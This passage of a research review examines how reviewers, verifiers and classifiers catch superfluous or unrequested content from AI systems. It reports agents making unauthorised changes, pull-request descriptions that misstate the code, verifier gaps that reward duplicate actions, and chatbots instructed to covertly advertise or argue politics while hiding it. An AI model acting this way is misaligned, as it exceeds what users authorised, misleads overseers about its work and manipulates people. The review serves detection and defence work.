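Of the six pull requests in the first column, three were too large, one had no clear benefit, one was more complicated than the problem required and one wasn't worth the project's limited resources. The three large ones may not be examples of superfluous content, because every line of a large change may be needed. The maintainers who closed one of them wanted the work in smaller pieces. The complicated one is a better example, since reviewers found that the project's existing themes could do the same job more simply. So reviewers can recognise that something is unnecessary by looking beyond the changed lines.

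The two studies suggest opposite answers, and neither settles which fault reviewers notice more. Abujadallah and colleagues chose bug fixes because technical problems are more likely to be the reason for rejecting them. None of their 14 categories is for unneeded code, so they may have counted objections to it under "wrong approach". Watanabe and colleagues found only one rejection for a bug, but reviewers may have noticed more bugs, since developers usually fix a bug and then merge the code. Of the 214 pull requests revised before merging, 102 received bug fixes and 58 were restructured, in some cases to remove duplication. Watanabe and colleagues don't report how many duplicates these revisions removed.

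Some reviewers may also reject an unfocused change without explaining why. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners, who said limited scope was one of the conditions for putting effort into reviewing AI-written code. If reviewers apply this condition, some of the unexplained rejections could be objections to excess.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers' conversations had 11.8% more rounds when AI wrote the code. Reviewers may have objected more, but a round can also be a question or an agent's reply. The figure also leaves out changes that passed without comment.

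Studies that categorize reviewers' comments don't count unneeded code separately. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) sorts comments from 18,000 reviews and finds that 44.4% concern correctness and reliability, while only 3.6% concern code design. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) finds that 38.5% of 19,007 comments on agents' pull requests concern what the code does, and 10% ask to undo or abandon something. Reviewers may ask to undo a change because it was unnecessary or because it was wrong.

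*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,400 changes that developers made in response to reviews, of which 75% concerned maintainability and 25% concerned function. It adds that reviewers can often comment on names or readability from the changed lines alone, but must understand the whole change to find a functional fault. Functional faults may therefore be harder to see than problems with names or readability. However, the changed lines alone don't show that a function duplicates one in another folder.

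### Patches that pass the tests but not the maintainers

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR asked four maintainers of three projects whether they would merge 296 patches by five AI models from 2024 and 2025, without telling them who or what had written the patches. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict they were with human code.

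For each refusal, the maintainers gave one main reason:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't fix the problem or has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something unrelated.
- **Code quality:** the patch is verbose, doesn't follow the project's standards, or has similar faults.

METR gives no count of refusals for unneeded code, because it groups verbosity with style and standards. It also shows the categories only as segments of a chart, without figures. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reports that maintainers often cited code quality, and quotes an executive who read the chart as showing few refusals for breaking code elsewhere. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* emphasises that a good share of the refusals were for basic functional errors. METR's earlier and smaller review,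 *Research Update* (2025), also grouped verbose code with code that was brittle or hard to read.

Even exact figures wouldn't show which kind of fault the maintainers were better at noticing. The tests had already removed many patches with wrong behaviour, so a larger share of the remaining complaints were about quality. But before the review, METR deleted stray debugging files, which are among the easiest superfluous content to spot, so that agents wouldn't lose marks for them. Each refused patch also had only one main reason for refusal, which was probably the error if the patch was both wrong and padded.

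METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. This suggests that some refusals reflect differences of opinion between reviewers, though on average the maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to acceptable.

### Descriptions that leave something out

A pull request's description gives the reviewer a rough specification. If it promises to fix a date error and the code also adds a new way of storing results, the reviewer can ask why. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked how well descriptions matched the code in 23,247 pull requests by five agents. A program scored each description from 0 to 1:

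score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type.

The scope part compares the length of the description with the size of the change. The file part checks whether the author changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests, and the task part checks whether the wording suits the type of task. The program counted any score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch and found 406, or 1.7%. That figure is rough and quite possibly too low, because the program caught only 55% of the mismatches in a sample of 600 that people had labelled.

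The researchers then sorted 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the code didn't contain. In 22.0%, it left out significant changes, and this rose to 40.5% for pull requests that restructured existing code. False claims may be overrepresented, because many of the 432 came from the program's results and the program gave the most weight to file types.

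Maintainers merged 28.3% of the pull requests with serious mismatches between description and code, and 80.0% of the others. Most of this gap may come from reviewers noticing false claims rather than understated scope. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched pull requests, and maintainers merged 3.4% of those. Three-quarters of the Copilot mismatches sorted by hand were claims of changes that the code didn't contain, which a reviewer can catch by looking for the change.

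When another agent, Cursor, wrote a description that didn't match its code, the most common problem was that it understated the scope of the change. Maintainers merged 68% of Cursor's mismatched pull requests and 73% of its others. With only 31 mismatched pull requests, that difference could easily be chance. The gap was larger for OpenAI Codex (63% and 87%), which also often understated the scope. It's unclear how much an understated description affects a reviewer's decision. The unmentioned changes weren't necessarily superfluous either, since an author can forget to mention something essential.

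AI coding agents don't seem to describe their work worse than people do. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people and found that the agents' descriptions were slightly more similar in meaning to the code. However, overall similarity might barely change if a description left out one small addition to the code.

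### Controlled tests of reviewers

Planting faults would show what reviewers miss, but little research compares unneeded code with wrong behaviour in this way. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) comes close, planting errors such as the wrong variable or function call, along with dead code, unneeded comments and "speculative generality", meaning flexibility that nobody needs yet. But the experiment was designed to compare code labelled as AI-written with unlabelled code, not types of fault.

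In *Comparing Bug Finding Tools with Reviews and Tests* (2017), three developers, including the one who wrote the code, inspected a program together. They found eight unnecessary if-clauses, while automated tools found one. The tools found seven variables that the program set but never used, while the developers found one. The tools did better where a mechanical search was enough, but not where finding the problem meant following the program's logic. They also couldn't detect logical faults, which reviewers can find by working through test cases.

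Automated reviewers are now very good at finding planted bugs, at least in short programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026), six models reviewed Python and Java functions. They accepted only about 1% of the buggy programs and rejected between 3.7% and 5.9% of the correct ones, depending on whether they also had to explain and fix the fault. But the models judged whether each program met its requirement, and a correct program with a useless block still meets it, so these results don't show how well the models would find superfluous code.

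Some automated reviewers may encourage unnecessary code. Farrag cites earlier work in which a model was too strict because it required unnecessary error handling. Zhong and colleagues found that code grew more in size and complexity when developers adopted suggestions from AI reviewers than when they adopted suggestions from people. The extra code may have been useful, since some suggestions fix real faults.

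Other automated judges ignore excess because they are told to. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), for example, instructs a model that grades code quality neither to reward nor to penalise unrelated extra work. *A Survey of Code Review Benchmarks and Evaluation Practices* (2026) found no benchmark from the era of large language models that tests whether an automated reviewer can split a change into its separate parts, a skill that would help in spotting unrelated work.

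*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* cites evidence that unrelated changes in a pull request distract reviewers and make them more likely to miss defects. A reviewer who misses a bug in such a pull request may have first had trouble separating out the unrelated changes.

### The unknown amount of superfluous code

Suppose reviewers object to unneeded code in 5 of 100 pull requests. They caught 83% of the cases if 6 pull requests contained such code, but only 10% if 50 did. Studies of live projects record the objections, but nobody knows how many pull requests contained unneeded code. Goel and colleagues could estimate such a total with the removal test, though the estimate depended heavily on the oracle. The nearest equivalent for pull requests is Huang and colleagues' redundancy score, but it measures similarity, not whether the project could do without the function.

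The number of bugs that reviewers miss is also unknown, but some of those bugs show up later. When a user reports a crash and a developer traces it to a pull request, researchers can count it as a missed bug. A duplicate date function works, so nobody reports it. Huang and colleagues warn that someone may fix a fault in one copy and forget the other, but if that causes trouble years later, the project's records will show an ordinary bug. A project's history therefore probably undercounts missed superfluous code more than it does missed errors.

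## Unrequested actions and hidden messages that pass inspection

When an AI agent sends payments or fills in forms, there may be no reviewer to read its changes line by line. Instead, a program called a verifier often checks the result. AppWorld and WorkArena, two benchmarks for such agents, use verifiers to decide whether an agent completed its task. Researchers also use the verifiers' results as rewards when they train agents, so an extra action that a verifier fails to flag can affect how later agents behave.

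In a 2026 audit, Abrich tested whether the verifiers in AppWorld and WorkArena reject a run in which the agent does the task correctly but also changes something else. In AppWorld, agents operate simulated everyday apps, such as a payment service and a music player. In WorkArena, they use a web browser to fill in forms and place orders in ServiceNow, a workplace software system.

### Editing a correct run

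The audit works like mutation testing, with the verifier in place of a program's tests:

1. Take the benchmark's own solution to a task, which is the correct run.
2. Edit it by hand to leave something out, change a value or add something unrequested.
3. Carry out the edited run from a clean start, using the same actions an agent would use.
4. Inspect the stored data with a separate check.
5. Run the verifier and record whether it passes the run.

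A pass counts as a confirmed false pass only if the separate check shows that the outcome is wrong. Without that check, Abrich would have counted some harmless edits as failures, because an app may ignore a repeated action.

The verifier for AppWorld's dinner task passes a run in which the agent sends the last of three payment requests twice. It checks which database tables changed and confirms that the agent didn't edit or delete any existing request. But it lists the new requests by receiver, so two identical requests to one coworker look the same as one.

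### What the verifiers passed

| Planted fault | Confirmed false passes, AppWorld | Confirmed false passes, WorkArena |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing or wrong work | 0 of 168 | 0 of 93 |
| Unrequested change | 6 of 48 | 36 of 36 |

WorkArena's verifier did pass nine runs that skipped a field, but they were harmless because the field already held the right value.

The figure of 6 in 48 makes AppWorld's verifiers look better at catching duplicates than they are. In 33 of the 48 runs, repeating the last action added nothing that the separate check could count. Of the other 15 runs, the verifiers rejected nine and passed six. Those six are three versions of the dinner task and three of a task in which the agent adds songs to a queue.

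In WorkArena, a script in the page sets a flag when an agent changes a field outside the task, and the verifier rejects the run if it finds the flag. But submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When the verifier ran only once, after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich filled in an extra field.

Running the verifier after every field helped, but the result depended on when the extra field was filled in. The verifier caught all 12 extra fields that Abrich filled in first. When the extra field came last, it caught all four drop-down menus but missed all eight text boxes and links to other records. Abrich attributes these misses to the browser, which reports a change to such a field only when the user moves on to something else, in these runs the submit button. A modified verifier that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 runs with an extra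 field and accepted all 12 correct ones.

These results don't show how often verifiers in general miss extra actions. Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' code, and warns that the contrast between extras and omissions partly reflects the choice of where to look. The 36 WorkArena runs cover 12 fields on two types of form, and another 48 planned comparisons gave no usable result. Abrich runs a company that develops tools for checking the effects of automated actions.

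Sun found a similar pattern in a study that Abrich describes. Sun altered the final data from valid runs in three benchmarks, and the verifiers rejected 100 of 110 harmful alterations. The ten they accepted were all changes outside the task, though all ten came from a single benchmark.

Adding a simple count to the verifier for each of these two tasks caught the duplicates. To see whether the stricter checks would reject good work, Abrich also applied them to 13 earlier runs by real agents that the original verifiers had passed, and they rejected none. But in one of those runs, the agent had queued the songs and then started playing them without being asked. Both versions of the verifier passed it, because counting songs doesn't show whether the music is playing.

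### An extra action that earns full reward

Three published methods train agents on a set of 90 AppWorld tasks that includes the three versions of the dinner task. One gives a reward of 1 if every test passes, another gives a reward equal to the fraction of tests that pass, and the third adds a bonus for progress towards passing them. All three calculate the reward from the test results alone, so an agent that sends a duplicate request gets the same reward as one that doesn't.

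Suppose an agent attempts the dinner task four times. Group relative policy optimization, a training method that one team has used on WorkArena tasks, compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then makes the agent more likely to repeat attempts that scored above the average and less likely to repeat those that scored below it.

| Attempt | Reward | Reward minus average | With the count check | Minus the new average |
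| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Correct | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Sends one request twice | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Forgets a coworker | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.5 |

With the original tests, training discourages the forgotten request but encourages the duplicate as much as the correct attempts. Training therefore doesn't push an agent to start sending duplicates, or to stop if it already does. With the count check, training discourages the duplicate too.

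Abrich didn't train an agent, so this is a prediction from the reward formulas. There is some evidence that agents repeat requests without anyone planting the fault. Agents created a payment request in 249 runs from 2024. In 29 of those runs they repeated the same request, and in six of the 29 the database ended up with two identical requests. All 29 runs failed their tests, so none of the repeats earned an undeserved pass. Nine failed partly because a test required exactly one new request. However, none of the 29 runs came from the two tasks with the gap.

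### Extras that agents add by themselves

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents do more than a user authorised, using 201 tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a set A of permitted changes. If W is the set of changes the agent made, then

unauthorised changes = W \ A,

which means everything in W that is not in A. Suppose a user asks an agent to reply to a customer's email about an outage. A contains the reply, so if the agent also comments on a linked internal ticket, the comment is unauthorised.

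Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that reached the user's goal also contained an unauthorised change. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, such as forwarding Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there are two emails with that title. The benchmark counts any change as unauthorised if the agent makes it before asking which email the user meant. Forwarding the wrong email is closer to an error than to an unrequested addition, so the 4.1% figure for unambiguous tasks better indicates how often agents add something.

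People can disagree even when the permissions are explicit. Three annotators who hadn't built the benchmark reviewed a sample of the changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those, but were divided on others.

Language-model judges can look for actions that an instruction didn't request. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) gave judges recordings of people using computers and asked whether each recording fulfilled the instruction paired with it, which was either the one the person had followed or one for a closely related task. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a recording in which the person completed the task but also published notes about product changes, a step the instruction didn't include.

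According to Abrich, the best judge, GPT-5.5, correctly labelled only 24.1% of the recordings with bad side effects. That figure understates how many it rejected, because a judge can reject a recording but give the wrong reason. On the harder part of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 rejected 90% of failed recordings. Even if every failed recording it accepted had a bad side effect, it rejected at least 70% of the recordings with bad side effects.

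### Adverts inside useful answers

Text can also contain things the user didn't ask for. Suppose the assistant ends its meeting summary with "The weekly meeting moves to Tuesday, and SlotPal can update everyone's calendar for free." The claim about SlotPal, an invented app, may be true and even helpful. Checking the facts won't show whether SlotPal paid for the mention.

In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals or writing a story. For some groups, the chatbot worked products into its answers. Between 67% and 88% of people in these groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant felt the chatbot was "just giving suggestions". About half of those whose answers carried a "Sponsored" link didn't notice it. People rated answers with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful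 than answers without adverts, though each group had only about 30 people.

On six benchmarks with checkable answers, adding adverts lowered a model's score by at most 2.6 percentage points, and on two of them the score rose slightly. Such tests can't detect an advert unless it interferes with the answer. But when GPT-4o judged whole conversations, it scored the version with adverts lower in every category. An automated judge may therefore penalise adverts that people don't mind, although the people and GPT-4o weren't rating the same answers.

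*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people notice when a chatbot steers them. The researchers asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a large catalogue and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Afterwards, they asked whether people had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had promoted. They measured detection accuracy as the share of the books a person named that were sponsored, and gave anyone who reported no bias a score of zero.

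| How the system promoted books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search results, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |

Most people didn't notice any steering. When the chatbot persuaded without hiding it, 22.3% reported bias. About 80% of the books they named were sponsored, so they could usually tell which ones the chatbot had favoured. Multiplying the two percentages gives the 17.9%.

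These figures may underestimate what people saw. Accuracy was only 35.1% for labelled books, even though the word "Sponsored" was on the screen. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't connect it with bias in the chatbot's advice.

The chatbot could usually promote sponsored books without inventing anything. Its descriptions of them were 67 words longer on average, and it was much more likely to add warnings to the other books or describe them flatly. The warnings and flat descriptions were the strongest predictors of which conversations ended with a sponsored choice. A reader who checked each sentence might find nothing false and nothing to delete, because part of the steering came from what the chatbot left out about the other books.

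### Classifiers that look for adverts

Software trained to recognise adverts does much better than people who don't know to look for them. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained several classifiers on answers from AI search engines, some containing adverts that language models had inserted. They then rewrote the adverts in new styles, as an advertiser might to avoid a filter. The table shows what share of the answers with adverts four of the classifiers caught.

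| Classifier | Adverts like those in training | Subtle, factual adverts by newer models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ModernBERT, labelling each token | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| MiniLM, comparing pairs of sentences | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| MPNet, comparing pairs of sentences | 92.6% | 59.2% |
| Random forest, using the words in each sentence | 91.4% | 43.0% |

Subtle adverts were significantly harder to detect than open ones in 26 of 28 comparisons. The simplest classifiers, which could most easily run on a phone, had the largest drop in performance.

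An ad blocker that deletes text has to identify exactly which words belong to the advert. The best classifier was less accurate at this, with F1 scores from 0.69 to 0.82, than at deciding whether an answer contained an advert, where it scored at least 0.99.

Adverts will also probably be rarer in practice than in the test, where 31% of answers had one. The best classifier wrongly flagged about 0.2% of clean answers. If only 100 of 10,000 answers contained an advert, it would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag about 22 clean ones, so nearly one flag in five would be a mistake. The test may have been easier than real use, because the prompts for the new styles required the model to mention the product by name. A classifier trained on such adverts might miss a chatbot that merely plays down the alternatives.

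### Eight weeks of covert political argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden persuasion over a longer period in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot and let them get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

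The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36. The researchers also estimated that the covert arguments would change the vote on a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the covert arguments' true effect on votes could be zero.

The effect was small partly because the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention. But rarity can't explain all of it, because the estimated effect on people who did receive an argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group.

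Participants seem to have noticed something, though not much. On a five-point scale, the covert group rated the chatbot about 0.13 points higher for trying to persuade them and 0.12 points higher for seeming biased. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it about as much as the others did. The open conversation raised the persuasion rating about twelve times as much, measured in standard deviations. Velez and colleagues conclude that participants noticed even this restrained treatment, but the averages don't show how many did or whether they could have named the subject.

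The researchers had also removed some of the most noticeable arguments. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged whether each mention of basic income sounded natural or forced. If a forced mention came in the last paragraph of a reply, the platform deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it.

### Accidental and deliberate extras

An agent that sends a duplicate payment request by accident doesn't adapt it to get past the verifier, and nobody benefits from it. Once someone knows that agents repeat requests, counting the requests will keep catching the duplicates. A paid mention of SlotPal is harder to keep catching because the advertiser benefits from it and can reword it if readers or filters start to notice.

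Hiding a message can make it less persuasive, though. In the bookshop experiment, instructing the chatbot to conceal its persuasion roughly halved detection but also cut the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%. Velez and colleagues argue that a company could get a larger effect by raising politics more often or arguing harder, but that either would make the effort easier to detect.

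Deliberate extras can also be useful. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups the chatbot had tried to persuade. Some of those who still kept it may have welcomed the recommendation.

Actions can also be useful but unauthorised. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one scripted agent reads a user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. This might improve the budget, but the user never gave permission.

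The same sentence about SlotPal could be honest advice in one answer and a paid advert in another, so a judge can't tell which it is from the sentence alone. The judge needs to know why the assistant included it, or to compare many answers and see whether SlotPal comes up more often than it should.

### Stating what may change

The simplest defence is to tell the agent the limits of the task. Qu and colleagues gave coding agents the same harmless tasks with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. In these paired tests, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% of runs without the statement and in none with it. The other agents and models they compared also overstepped more often without it.

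Making agents ask first also helps. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, instructing three models to confirm changes with the user reduced unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but it also lowered the rate at which the models reached the user's goal by 13 to 17 percentage points. Showing a preview of each change lowered that rate less, but it clearly reduced unauthorised changes for only one of the three models.

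These instructions help when an agent misjudges what the user wants, but they work only if the agent follows them. If the chatbot's operator has secretly instructed it to promote SlotPal, it may do so even when a manager writes "recommend no products".

### Counting effects

Counting works even if the agent ignores its instructions, because the check comes after the agent acts. But somebody has to choose what to count for each task, as the run that started the music showed. Abrich suggests comparing all the stored data with the expected result instead. This would catch extras that nobody had predicted, including the music if the expected result recorded that it was off. The check would still have to ignore legitimate differences, such as timestamps, and allow for tasks with more than one correct result.

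An ordinary text answer has no single expected result to compare it with. Counting how often a chatbot names each product could reveal a pattern across thousands of answers, but one mention of a product such as SlotPal wouldn't prove anything.

### Requiring a reason for each part

A judge can also go through an output piece by piece and ask why each part is there. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) instructs judges to do this for coding agents by listing every action and labeling it, for example as part of the request, a necessary side effect, an expansion of the task or a destructive shortcut. The judge then has to assess an unneeded deletion even if it is one of many useful-looking steps and the agent claims success.

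Requiring a justification for each part of an output should work well against a second identical payment request, which is hard to justify. It is weaker against extras with a plausible purpose. An advert for SlotPal, for example, is easy to justify because SlotPal can update a calendar. When models had to justify each part of their own code, they still kept nearly two-thirds of the unneeded code.

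### Removing parts and retesting

A verifier that passes runs with superfluous actions could still help detect them if a program repeats the run without one of the actions. AppWorld's verifier passes the dinner run with four requests and also with three, so the fourth request wasn't needed for the pass. This method relies on the verifier to reject runs with something missing, and Abrich's results suggest that these verifiers do that well. The same method should expose the extra fields in WorkArena.

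It would need one more run for each action, each starting from a fresh copy of the data, because nobody can unsend a real payment request. It would also mark actions as unneeded if the user wanted them but the verifier didn't check for them.

With text, a judge can delete the words about SlotPal and confirm that the summary still gives every decision. But deletion can't undo the steering in the bookshop experiment, because cutting the praise for a sponsored book wouldn't restore what the chatbot left out about the other books.

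Comparing whole answers is a more promising way to detect that kind of bias. Velez and colleagues propose that outside auditors send a chatbot the same questions over time and look for a shift towards political content. At the rate in their experiment, 100 ordinary conversations would contain only three or four mentions of basic income, so auditors would need many conversations or questions chosen to bring up money and work. They would also need answers from before the change, or from an unmodified version of the chatbot, to know how often basic income normally comes up.
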